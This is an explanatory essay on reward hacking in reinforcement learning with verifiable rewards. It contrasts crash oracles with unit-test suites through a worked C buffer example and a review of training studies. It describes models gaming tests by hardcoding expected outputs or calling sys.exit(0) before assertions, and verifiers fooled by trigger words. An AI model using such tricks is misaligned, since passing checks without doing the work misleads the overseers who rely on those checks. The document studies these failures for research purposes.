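# Why crash oracles and unit-test verifiers invite different kinds of reward hacking

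## What the two verifiers check

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts and adjusting it so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. The score is called the reward. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, have often based the reward on human ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. The ratings are subjective and cost money to collect.

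When a model writes code, a program called a *verifier* can run it and determine whether it earns reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a technical report on open language models, introduced the term *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for training on a verifier's results. RLVR makes a small change to the older method, replacing the model that predicted human preferences with a function that checks the answer. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), lists pass/fail tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics among the typical verifiers.

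A round of RLVR goes like this. The model receives a task $t$ and writes a response $y$, usually several. The verifier returns $R(t,y)$, which is 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters so that accepted responses become more likely and rejected ones less likely. In the notation of Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, slightly adapted, the whole procedure maximises

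$$J = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,y}\,[R(t,y)],$$

which is the probability of acceptance, averaged over tasks and responses. Nothing else enters the objective. Whatever the verifier accepts, training makes more common, whether or not the response did what the task's author wanted.

*Reward hacking* is earning reward without achieving the task's goal. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes it as exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the task, which suggests a deliberate trick. The broader definition is more useful for studying verifiers because the training update is the same when a model makes an honest mistake and its program happens to pass.

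### A crashing input and a list of tests

A program written in C or C++ can read or write memory it shouldn't, and it often carries on with a wrong value and no visible sign of the error. A *sanitizer* is checking code that the compiler builds into the program to catch such errors as they occur. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation gives a C++ example that reserves an array of 100 integers, releases it, and then reads one of its elements. With the sanitizer compiled in, the program stops at that read, prints a report, and exits with a non-zero code, the usual signal of failure. The report gives the type of error (heap-use-after-free), the size of the read, and the source lines where the program reserved, released, and read the memory. AddressSanitizer also catches other errors, including access beyond the end of an array and releasing the same memory twice. It makes the program run about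 half as fast.

A *crash oracle* runs a fixed program on an input that the model submits. The input is called a *proof of concept* (PoC) when it serves as evidence of a particular bug. The model earns its reward if the program crashes or a sanitizer reports an error.

With a unit-test suite, the model searches for a program that fits given inputs, rather than for an input to a given program as it does under a crash oracle. The task describes what the code should do, and the model submits a program. The grader runs it on a fixed list of inputs and gives the reward if every output matches the expected one. Each comparison is often an *assertion*, a line that stops the run with an error if its condition is false, and a run that ends without an error counts as a pass.

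### One case or every case

Let $P$ be a program, $x$ an input, and $S(x)$ the output that the specification, the statement of what the program should do, requires for $x$. The author of a bug-finding task wants to know whether

$$\exists x:\ P \text{ fails on } x,$$

that is, whether there is some input $x$ that makes $P$ fail. This is an *existential claim*. The author of a programming task wants to know whether

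$$\forall x:\ P(x) = S(x),$$

that is, whether for every input $x$ the program's output is what the specification says. This is a *universal claim*.

Those are the *intended claims*. A verifier's *checked claim*, the one it tests, is narrower. A crash oracle checks that $P$ fails on one submitted input $x_0$. A test suite checks that $P(x_i)=S(x_i)$ for each of $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The failure on $x_0$ proves the existential claim, and $x_0$ is its *witness*. Correct outputs on $n$ inputs don't prove the universal claim, however large $n$ is, unless those inputs are all the possible ones. A single wrong output refutes the universal claim, so a failing test is as conclusive as a crash, but the reward is given for passing, which is weaker evidence.

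Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* argues that testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...". His example is a machine whose documentation promised correct multiplication of any two 27-bit integers. Testing all $2^{54}$ pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would by his estimate take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Testing only a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases. His solution was to reason from the structure of the mechanism instead of treating it as a black box.

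The remark overstates slightly. Hillel Wayne, who writes about software correctness, notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that tests do show whether a function is correct on the inputs they cover, and that exhaustive testing proves it correct when it has few enough inputs. For example, a computer can check a claim about every date within 10,000 years of today, which covers some seven million dates. Most programming tasks that a model is given have too many possible inputs to test them all.

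A long search that finds no crash also doesn't show that the program has no crashing input. Kang and Kim (2026) make this precise in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. Logicians call a statement $\Sigma_1$ if it has the form "some $w$ passes a check that always finishes", and $\Pi_1$ if it has the form "every $w$ passes". "Program $P$ has a crashing input" is $\Sigma_1$, provided that the check runs $P$ for a stated number of steps, since $P$ might otherwise run forever. Kang and Kim consider a search that uses any computable method of proposing inputs and any computable rule for giving up. Any crash it reports is real. But Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt, and Kang and Kim derive from this that the search must report "nothing found" on infinitely many programs that do have a crashing input. A run of failed attempts looks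 the same whether there is nothing to find or the next attempt would have found a crash. A better model finds more of the crashes within a given budget, but when it finds none, that still doesn't prove the program has none.

A test suite is also such a search, since it looks for a wrong output and has a rule for when to stop adding tests. Kang and Kim add two qualifications. First, a real computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so in principle someone could check them all, though in practice there are far too many. Second, the theorem excludes only a procedure that works for all programs. A particular program may still have a proof of safety, for example from a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out the failure.

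### Where reward and intent come apart

A *false positive* is a submission that the verifier accepts although the intended claim is not met. A *false negative* is a submission that it rejects although the intended claim is met. Toolmakers commonly use "false positive" for a sanitizer's report of a memory error that never happened, which is better called a false alarm. Moya and colleagues call the fraction of accepted submissions that are false positives the *hacked share*.

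Moya and colleagues assume no false negatives so they can study false positives alone. For a test suite, that assumption is fair only if every expected output follows from what the task asked. Crash oracles also produce false negatives when the task is to find a vulnerability of any kind. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in telnetd, a remote-login server, that let attackers log in without a password and take full control of the machine. More than 212,000 internet-connected devices were vulnerable. Because the flaw corrupts no memory, an oracle that checks only for memory errors would give no reward to a submission that demonstrated it perfectly.

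Reward can diverge from intent in three ways. The first is that the verifier can be wrong about the very thing it checks. LLVM says that AddressSanitizer gives no false alarms, and advises anyone who thinks they have seen one to look again. But it also warns that the check for overflows in containers such as C++ vectors is prone to false alarms, for instance when only part of a program is instrumented. Unit tests can also fail a correct program if a busy grading machine makes it exceed the time limit. In mathematics, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) builds on earlier findings that rule-based checkers, which extract a final answer and compare it with the key, systematically accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones.

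A verdict can also be right when the claim being checked is not the intended one. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a training environment of 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a model has to hack to earn reward. One available hack is to recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs directly. The grader correctly finds that all $n$ outputs match, but the program is useless. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), on a system of agents that audits code among other tasks, describes the corresponding limit for bug finding. A working exploit demonstrates a reachable path but does not show how far the vulnerability extends or how much harm it can do.

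Finally, the model can bypass the check. In the same environment of 103 problems, it can call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends a Python program at once and signals success. If the call comes before the assertions, nothing is compared and the run still looks like a pass. Bug-finding verifiers can be bypassed too. *RECEIPT* (2026), on finding flaws that let an attacker run scripts in a victim's browser, warns that an agent that can watch the verification and run arbitrary commands can fake the success signal without a real exploit, so the check must actually run, and out of the agent's reach. A model can also manipulate its reward when the code it submits runs in the same process as the tests. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls the rewards from a deterministic checker such as a test suite "reliable and not directly manipulable" by the model in training, which may be true of a checker that compares a short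 final answer with a key but is not true in this case.

Better instrumentation reduces wrong verdicts, and isolation blocks the bypass. Neither fixes the mismatch between claims, because even a flawless grader on an isolated machine checks only $n$ instances.

No one can determine the hacked share from the training log alone, either. Moya and colleagues compare two situations with the same tasks, verifier, starting model and training algorithm, where every accepted response is correct in one and some are incorrect in the other. Correctness affects training only through the verdicts, which are the same in both situations, so the logs have the same distribution. A monitor that uses only the log therefore raises its alarm equally often whether or not hacks exist. Detecting hacks requires outside information, such as audits of whether a sample of accepted responses is correct. The result is about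 guarantees, and a person who reads the logged programs and knows what they should do is using outside information. Still, a rising reward curve alone is no evidence that the hacked share is low.

### The argument from verification

The difference between the two claims has led several writers to think that some tasks suit automatic checking far better than others. Glazunov and Brand (2024) list "Perfect Verification" among their principles in a June 2024 post from Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, on Naptime, its framework for letting a language model look for bugs. They observe that checking a solution introduces ambiguity in many reasoning tasks, but that a vulnerability task can be set up so that a program verifies the solution "automatically with absolute certainty". In Naptime the model reads source code, runs Python scripts and uses a debugger on a program compiled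 with AddressSanitizer. When the model reports success, a separate controller checks whether the success condition, typically a crash, holds, instead of relying on the model's report. Glazunov and Brand proposed the principle to make benchmarks reliable and did not extend it to training.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. Under his "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how well its solutions can be checked. He breaks verifiability into five properties: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checking, checking many solutions at once, a verdict that tracks quality closely, and a score that can rank solutions. Wei does not distinguish crashes from tests. He uses code as one example of how preparation makes checking easy, provided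 the test cases have "ample coverage". On this view, the weakness of a test suite is a matter of degree, a kind of noise that more work on the tests can reduce.

Hamidreza Saghir's April 2026 essay *The verification asymmetry* argues that attackers and defenders face different kinds of verification problem. An attacker needs to know whether a vulnerability exists, and one working exploit settles that, which gives reinforcement learning a clean reward. A defender needs to know whether any threat has slipped through. When a defensive agent examines an alert and declares all clear, a correct verdict and a missed attack look the same at that moment, and the miss may surface only months later, when stolen data appears for sale. Citing Dijkstra, Saghir applies the same distinction to programming, where one can check whether a change passes the tests but not whether it breaks nothing. He allows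 that training an attacking and a defending agent against each other gives the defender a score. But the defender then learns only the attacks its opponent can produce, so knowing whether the defence is complete requires knowing whether the attacker can produce every possible attack, which is the same kind of universal question.

Together, these arguments imply that a model should find it hard to earn a crash oracle's reward without the intended result, because the submission that earns the reward is itself proof of that result. A test suite should be much easier to hack, because the program only has to be right on the listed inputs. The prediction about crash oracles has support from practice. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a report on their work at the AI company Anthropic, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call AddressSanitizer "a perfect crash oracle"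 and write that they had not yet met a false positive.

A crash proves only that the program crashed, as Glazunov and Brand's own results illustrate. They ran Naptime on a benchmark from Meta in which the model must crash small C++ programs by corrupting their memory. A number of the programs contained a helper function, `decode_char`, that aborts on any character other than a hexadecimal digit. The function often ran directly on the model's input, so one stray character was enough to crash the program without corrupting any memory. In the sample program printed in the post, reaching the intended goal also trips an assertion, so the oracle could not distinguish the easy crash from the hard one. When Glazunov and Brand removed the offending assertion, a single line of code, and ran the tests again, GPT-4 Turbo's score over twenty attempts fell by more than a quarter, from 0.76 to 0.55. GPT-3.5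 Turbo's fell from 0.56 to 0.39, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's barely moved, from 0.60 to 0.58. Some of this may be chance variation between runs.

The problem is worse in large projects because they contain dozens of reachable crashes, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a language model trained partly with a crash-based reward. Even a genuine memory error may be unimportant. Shakevsky and colleagues note that a sanitizer crash usually comes from a test harness, a small program that feeds inputs straight into one part of the software, and that an expert must still judge what the crash means. The harness may need privileges that no attacker has, the operating system's defences may block any exploit, and reading a single byte out of bounds may be useless on its own. To account for this, Carlini and colleagues grade crashes on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control of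 the program's execution, and use a further run of the model to check each finding and filter out bugs that are technically valid but minor.

The reply is right about what a crash proves, but that doesn't make the two verifiers equivalent. Shakevsky and colleagues address the problem by requiring a submission to demonstrate an attacker's capability, such as running code or reading a file, against a realistically deployed system. This is still an existential claim, so one successful attack proves it. Adding a thousand cases to a test suite still doesn't prove its claim about every input. A crash oracle accepts the wrong thing when its author has asked for less than they wanted, whereas a test suite can do so even when its author has written down exactly what they wanted, because no list of cases can check all of it.

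## One faulty function graded both ways

A small example quantifies this difference. The function, its bugs, and the mix of right and wrong programs are invented so that a reader can check every probability by hand.

A C function reads a record from a network connection. The record's first byte gives a length from 0 to 255, and that many characters follow, the last of them a newline. The function copies the characters into a buffer with room for 201 and then overwrites the newline with a zero byte, which marks the end of a string in C. The specification requires the function to refuse any record longer than 201 characters and to return an empty string when the length is 0.

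Bug A is a missing size check. For any length from 202 to 255, the copy runs past the end of the buffer, so 54 of the 256 possible lengths trigger it. Bug B is a missing check for an empty record. At length 0, the only length that triggers it, there is no last character to overwrite, so the function writes its zero byte just before the start of the buffer. Whether an input triggers either bug depends only on its length. Both graders run the code with AddressSanitizer compiled in, so they detect either error when it occurs.

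The *failure rate* $\theta$ of a faulty program is the share of possible inputs on which it misbehaves. It is 54/256 (about 21%) for bug A and 1/256 (about 0.4%) for bug B.

### Reward for passing tests

Suppose the task is to write this function, and a model submits 1,000 programs. Of these, 300 are correct, 100 contain only bug A, 100 contain only bug B, and 500 fail on every input. The test suite consists of $n$ lengths, each drawn at random and independently from the 256, with the result that the specification requires. A program with failure rate $\theta$ passes one such test with probability $1-\theta$, and it passes all of them with probability

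$$(1-\theta)^n.$$

The formula is standard in software testing. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) gives its complement, $1-(1-\theta)^n$, as the probability that $n$ independent tests reveal at least one failure.

With three tests, a program with bug A passes 49% of the time and a program with bug B 98.8% of the time. The suite accepts the 300 correct programs, about 49 with bug A and about 99 with bug B. That makes 148 wrong programs among 448 accepted, a hacked share of 33%. With 100 tests, a program with bug A has about a five in 100 billion chance of passing. A program with bug B still passes 67.6% of the time, and the hacked share falls to 18%.

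| Random tests | Pass rate with bug A | Pass rate with bug B | Hacked share | Chance that an accepted program fails on a random length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49.1% | 98.8% | 33.0% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9.4% | 96.2% | 26.0% | 0.58% |
| 100 | about 0 | 67.6% | 18.4% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.003% |

Getting the hacked share below 1% takes 894 random tests, more than three times the number of possible lengths, because random draws repeat.

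As the last two columns show, going from three tests to 100 cuts the hacked share by less than half but cuts the chance of a failure in use more than thirtyfold, because the programs that drop out are the ones that fail often. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derive the general pattern for software whose faults programmers fix as they appear. A fault with failure rate $\lambda$ stays hidden through a usage time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so its expected contribution to later failures is $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$, which is largest when $\lambda = 1/t$. Faults with a much higher failure rate have probably been found already, and those with a much lower rate cause few failures. For an ordinary user of the accepted programs, 100 tests are therefore much better than three. But an attacker who knows about bug B will send a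 length of 0 every time, so the hacked share is the better guide for anyone worried about that attacker.

Real graders don't know which programs contain which bug, so they have to infer a failure rate from passed tests. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility company wanted to show that the system would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. For 99% confidence, it needed 4,603 simulated demands without a failure, because a system with that failure rate would pass that many only 1% of the time. By the same calculation, three passed tests exclude only failure rates above 78%, and 100 passed tests exclude only those above 4.5%, which is more than ten times the failure rate of Bug B.

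How confident one should be in a program that has passed its tests depends on what one believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that an observer with no prior knowledge who sees a program run for some period without failure should give even odds that it will run for at least as long again. In the constructed example, a program that has passed 100 tests would pass another 100 with probability 94%, but only because the example assumes that 300 of the 1,000 submissions are correct. If a weaker model submitted 30 correct programs, the same 200 with bug A or bug B, and 770 that always fail, the same 100 tests would give a hacked share of 69% instead of 18%. The hacked share therefore depends on the model as well as the test suite, and a suite that looks adequate for a strong model may reward mostly wrong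 programs from a weak one, or on a harder task.

The example's grouping of programs by bug resembles one that has been used on real programs. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, studied more than 2.5 million programs submitted to a programming competition website for over 1,500 problems. He ran programs on benchmarks of mostly 2,500 or 10,000 inputs and grouped the programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. Such sites also accept wrong programs. *Who Judges the Judge* (2023) reports that 43.4% of 939 problems had at least one wrong solution judged correct.

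### Trying again until something passes

A model in training usually gets several attempts at a task. One might expect repeated attempts to raise the hacked share, since each gives a wrong program another chance to slip through. Let $a$ be the probability that the suite accepts a submission, and $f$ the probability that it accepts one that is wrong. With three tests, $a = 0.448$ and $f = 0.148$. If the model writes a new program after each rejection and stops at the first pass, the probability that the pass comes on attempt $k$ and is wrong is $(1-a)^{k-1}f$. Summing over all $k$ gives

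$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-a)^{k-1}f = \frac{f}{a} \approx 0.33,$$

the same hacked share as before. Only the quantity changes. One attempt on each of 1,000 such tasks yields 300 correct programs and 148 wrong ones that earn reward, whereas trying until something passes yields 670 correct and 330 wrong.

The result assumes that every attempt is a fresh draw from the same mix of programs. It fails if the model resubmits the same program and the grader draws new tests each time. Littlewood and Wright note that an unrepaired faulty system will pass even a test of 4,603 demands if it is retested enough times. With 100 fresh tests per try, a program with bug B needs about 1.5 tries on average to pass, and the hacked share climbs from 18% towards 25%. Keeping the tests fixed across attempts prevents this.

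The result also fails for a collection of tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of the original task and the harder one with 30 correct programs in 1,000, and both are graded with three tests. The hacked share is 47% after one attempt per task, and 58% if the model keeps trying until it passes every task. The share within each kind of task stays the same, but with retries the hard tasks, where most passes are wrong, supply as many passes as the easy ones. A training run that allows more attempts on the tasks a model finds hard will therefore collect a larger proportion of wrong programs.

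### Reward for a crash

When one program contains both bugs and a crash oracle grades the records that the model submits, 55 of the 256 lengths succeed. Each of the 55 triggers a real memory error, so the model cannot get a false positive accepted by trying repeatedly.

Almost all the reward goes to inputs that trigger bug A, though, because a random crashing input triggers it 54 times out of 55. Random search takes about five tries on average to trigger bug A and 256 to trigger bug B. If the model makes eight random attempts per round of training, 85% of rounds contain at least one input that triggers bug A, and 3% contain one that triggers bug B. Most updates therefore reinforce only long records. As long records become more likely, every other input becomes less likely, including the empty record that triggers bug B.

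Whether anything has gone wrong depends on what the task author wanted. If the aim was to find any memory error, the hacked share is zero. If the task author already knew about bug A and wanted a new one, 98% of the random inputs that earn reward are false positives, even though the program, oracle and inputs are the same. `decode_char` caused this problem in Naptime.

A model that tries $k$ random inputs exposes a fault with probability $1-(1-\theta)^k$, which rises with the failure rate $\theta$. A faulty program passes $n$ random tests with probability $(1-\theta)^n$, which falls as $\theta$ rises. A hundred random lengths expose bug B 32% of the time, so a program with that bug passes a hundred such tests 68% of the time. The same number of lengths almost always exposes bug A. Among faulty programs, rewarding passed tests therefore selects for faults that rarely show, while rewarding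 crashes selects for faults that show easily.

Fixing whatever a random crash search finds removes bug A first and leaves bug B, and so does keeping whatever passes a random test suite. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in ordinary debugging, where faults with high failure rates tend to appear first, so each later improvement takes longer. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults had each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

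### Beyond random lengths

An experienced tester would choose the smallest and largest lengths, 0 and 255, rather than draw three at random, and every program with bug A or bug B would fail at least one of those two tests. Hamlet and Taylor discuss such "special-values testing" as a way of seeking failures, which they distinguish from seeking confidence that a program works in daily use. Confidence requires tests that resemble typical use, and these may seldom include the unusual inputs that make programs fail. If only one record in 1,000 in real traffic were longer than 201 characters, a program with bug A would pass all of 100 tests drawn from that traffic about 90% of the time.

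Choosing tests systematically helps only if the tester already suspects where the bug is. Hamlet and Taylor compared random testing with dividing the inputs into classes and testing each class, and in most of their simulations random testing was at least 80% as effective. Classes gave a clear advantage when they were small and concentrated where failures were likely. For this function, a tester who reads the specification might divide the lengths at 201 and draw two tests from the lower class and one from the upper. These tests catch every program with bug A, but programs with bug B pass 99% of the time, slightly more often than with three random tests, because length 0 is still one of 202 values in the lower class. The tester would have to think of the empty record to give length 0 its own class, and a program that passes at 0 and 255 may still fail at 137.

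With one length byte, a grader can avoid the choice by running all 256 cases. Two bytes would need 65,536 cases, and four would need over four billion.

Language models increasingly write the tests, and their choices are neither random nor expert. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write unit tests, with a reward proportional to the share of the code's branches that a passing test exercised. The model learned to favour ordinary inputs and overlook boundary conditions, so they changed the reward to rise steeply near full coverage. Full coverage would not be enough to expose bug B, because the bug is a missing branch, and lengths of 5 and 210 together exercise every branch the faulty program has.

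Generated tests also tend to resemble one another. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, model this by replacing $n$ in the formula with an effective number of tests,

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the tests' success in catching errors. However many tests one adds, $n_{\text{eff}}$ never exceeds $1/\rho$. If $\rho$ were 0.1, then 100 tests would count as about nine, some 11% of the programs with bug A would pass, and the hacked share would be 26% instead of 18%. On 1,840 contest problems, Ma and colleagues found that the proportion of wrong programs caught did level off as they added random tests. Adding simple hints from human solutions, such as boundary values, helped only modestly. On the problems from one contest site, it raised the proportion for which 50 tests rejected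 every known wrong program from 23% to 28%. The edges of a real problem are evidently harder to identify than 0 and 255.

The submitted programs are not random draws either. Ma and colleagues found that errors in programs written by language models cluster tightly, while human errors are widely scattered. A model that habitually omits the empty-record case may omit it from both its programs and its tests, and then adding more of its own tests will not remove bug B.

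In a crash search, the same habits can help the model. A model that has read about many buffer errors will probably try lengths of 0 and 255 among its first few inputs, and it may find bug B in two attempts instead of 256. The failure rate that matters here is therefore the probability that the model's next guess triggers the fault, which can be high even when few of the possible inputs trigger it.

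## Training on tests that accept wrong answers

The constructed example compared three tests with 100 by arithmetic, on an invented mix of programs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made nearly the same comparison by training models on MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of short exercises that each have a description and about three tests. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests for each exercise. Zhang trained copies of one model on the same 250 exercises with the same settings and amount of computation, rewarding half of the copies for passing the original tests and the other half for passing the extra ones.

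### Three tests or a hundred

The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, is small, with 1.5 billion parameters. It learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that compares a model's responses to the same task with one another. For each exercise the model wrote eight programs, and program $i$ received the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, 1 or 0, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative one less likely. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the exercise has no effect in that round.

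Each version of the training ran for 400 steps with each of five random seeds. Before seeing results, Zhang preregistered the analysis and the criterion for the main question, which was whether training on the weak tests makes the model worse at new exercises. A loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as harmless.

Models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher than the others on 292 exercises outside the training set, with the extra tests used to grade both groups. The upper bound on that gap, at 95% confidence, was 0.75 points, half the limit. But training in either version gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP exercises and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, a second collection, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain.

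During training, the models with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the models with the extra tests, but this advantage did not appear on the new exercises. The reward curves alone would have made the models with the weaker, original tests look like much better programmers.

Zhang counted a rewarded program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. By that count the hacked share was about 15%, less than half the 33% that three random tests gave in the constructed example. But the extra tests can also be wrong, so Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives using written rules. Some came from faults in the extra tests, which had rejected correct code, used inputs that the exercise rules out, required a convention that the program had reasonably not followed, or timed out. Code that was actually wrong made up 47.57% of the false positives.

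That figure was 68.84% and then 59.91% under earlier versions of the rules. Each added rule could only excuse programs, so the revisions made the result less dramatic. The wrong programs cluster on a few exercises, which makes the 95% interval wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%. With the excused programs removed, the hacked share was nearer 7% than 15%. That count misses any program that passes both sets of tests and is still wrong. Zhang discloses that language models wrote the analysis code and drafted the text, while the human author made every ruling on individual exercises.

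The false positives were predictable. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the fraction that failed the extra ones. This fraction had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the exercise's later share of false positives. On the 77 exercises that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, against 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the tests of 18 exercises would have removed about half of the false positives. But sixteen samples miss rare errors, and training later produced false positives on 74 exercises that the check had not flagged.

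Zhang repeated the design with two more small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using success criteria fixed in advance. Genuinely wrong code made up 45.37% of the false positives for deepseek-coder and 62.78% for Llama, whose false positives Zhang had audited less thoroughly. The check on the untrained model again predicted where the false positives would fall, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. Across all held-out exercises, the loss stayed within the 1.5-point limit for both models, although Llama's interval on the MBPP exercises alone extends past it.

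On the 47 new MBPP exercises whose original tests were leaky, the Qwen models that had trained on the weak tests did 1.60 points worse than the others. Five exercises accounted for 60% of that difference. The result did not carry over to DeepSeek, where the difference reversed, or to Llama, where the effect was too uncertain to interpret.

### Errors the model already made

The hacked share for the Qwen models was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. It should have risen if training had taught them to exploit the weak tests. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

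Zhang then sampled the three untrained models on 11 exercises where the original tests kept accepting the same kind of error. Among programs that passed those tests but failed the extra ones, the typical wrong output was at least as common before training as after in 9 of the 11 cases. On the exercise where the original tests accepted the most wrong programs, all 55 genuinely wrong programs differed from one another, so the model had not settled on a single trick. Zhang concludes that training on the weak tests selected errors the models already made and did not teach new ones.

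GRPO partly explains this. A correct program and an accepted wrong one in the same group receive the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favor either. Both become more likely at the expense of rejected programs, and if they grow in proportion, the share of accepted programs that are wrong stays the same. Moya and colleagues derive that, in general, this share grows only when updates raise the probability of accepted errors proportionally faster than that of correct responses.

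Training still pushed towards wrong code. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so only wrong programs received positive advantage. The proportion of such groups did not grow. Zhang suspected that 400 steps might be too few to see growth and reran the DeepSeek and Llama versions from scratch for 800 steps, with three seeds each. None of the 12 runs showed such groups becoming more common. The DeepSeek runs were precise enough to rule out a substantial rise, but the Llama runs would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

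### Errors that repeat and errors that average out

A fixed test suite accepts the same wrong program every time the model writes it. Much of the research on imperfect verifiers assumes a different kind of error, where the verifier gets some verdicts wrong at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what GRPO does in that case. Suppose the verifier accepts a correct response with probability $\text{TPR}$ (the true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability $\text{FPR}$ (the false positive rate), and let $D = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers a given prompt wrongly, it changes during training at the rate

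$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{D}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the reward.

Everything on the right apart from $D$ is positive, so the sign of $D$ alone determines the direction. Wrong responses eventually disappear if the verifier accepts correct ones more often, and become dominant if it accepts wrong ones more often. The size of $D$ affects only the speed. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python exercises with artificially corrupted verdicts, and it switched from improving to deteriorating at $D = 0$, as predicted.

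MBPP's original tests accept correct programs far more often than wrong ones, so $D$ is well above zero and the formula predicts that the wrong programs will disappear. Zhang found that they mostly persisted, because $D$ is an average over all wrong programs. If a verifier accepts 15% of wrong programs at random, each one gets an average reward of 0.15, compared with 1 for a correct program, and every round of training favours the correct one. But if the verifier always accepts the same 15%, those programs get the same reward as a correct program, however long training lasts.

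We can therefore infer little about weak tests from findings about random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and inverted every verdict in randomly chosen groups of programs. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected advantage of program $i$ is $(1-2\varepsilon)A_i$, which is closer to zero than the original $A_i$ but has the same sign as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. In late evaluations, the average score was within 1 point of the uncorrupted runs at rates up to 20%, within about 2 points at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. With only three to six runs per setting, a loss of 2.9 points at the 20% rate remains possible.

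Random error is not always this mild. Inverting 10% of the verdicts on single programs lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though this result comes from only two runs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, also cites a case where Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were wrong.

Plesner and colleagues draw new random errors each time the model is given an exercise, and they state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Their uncorrupted verifier is MBPP's original suite, which has three tests per exercise, and they score the trained models with the same tests. A wrong program that passes all three tests counts as correct in every run. They therefore measured the effect of adding random errors to a verifier that already had persistent ones.

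In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced persistent errors into a verifier. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the true score alongside the reward. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% slowed learning but barely changed final performance. Errors that depended on the response did far more damage. One verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another any response containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report accuracy after training of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" verifier and 0.6% with the "python" verifier.

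Responses with "Certainly" began with the word and continued with an ordinary worked solution, usually a correct one. In responses with "python", the model wrote code and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues describe this difference using a pattern's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage a correct verifier would give to responses containing it. When a pattern was common at the start and its conditional advantage was negative, training collapsed. When it was common and the advantage was positive, accuracy rose and then stalled. Rare patterns with a positive advantage also spread, because they became more common as correct answers did. Rare patterns with a negative advantage disappeared before they did any harm.

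The verifier's error rate before training did not predict how well the trained models performed. With a verifier that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the true value, accuracy stalled at a mediocre level. When Egashira and colleagues halved this range by cutting off one side, the verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet the models ended up worse. They argue that a one-sided range trains the model to overestimate or underestimate.

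Persistent false negatives were much less harmful, even in an extreme case. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums.

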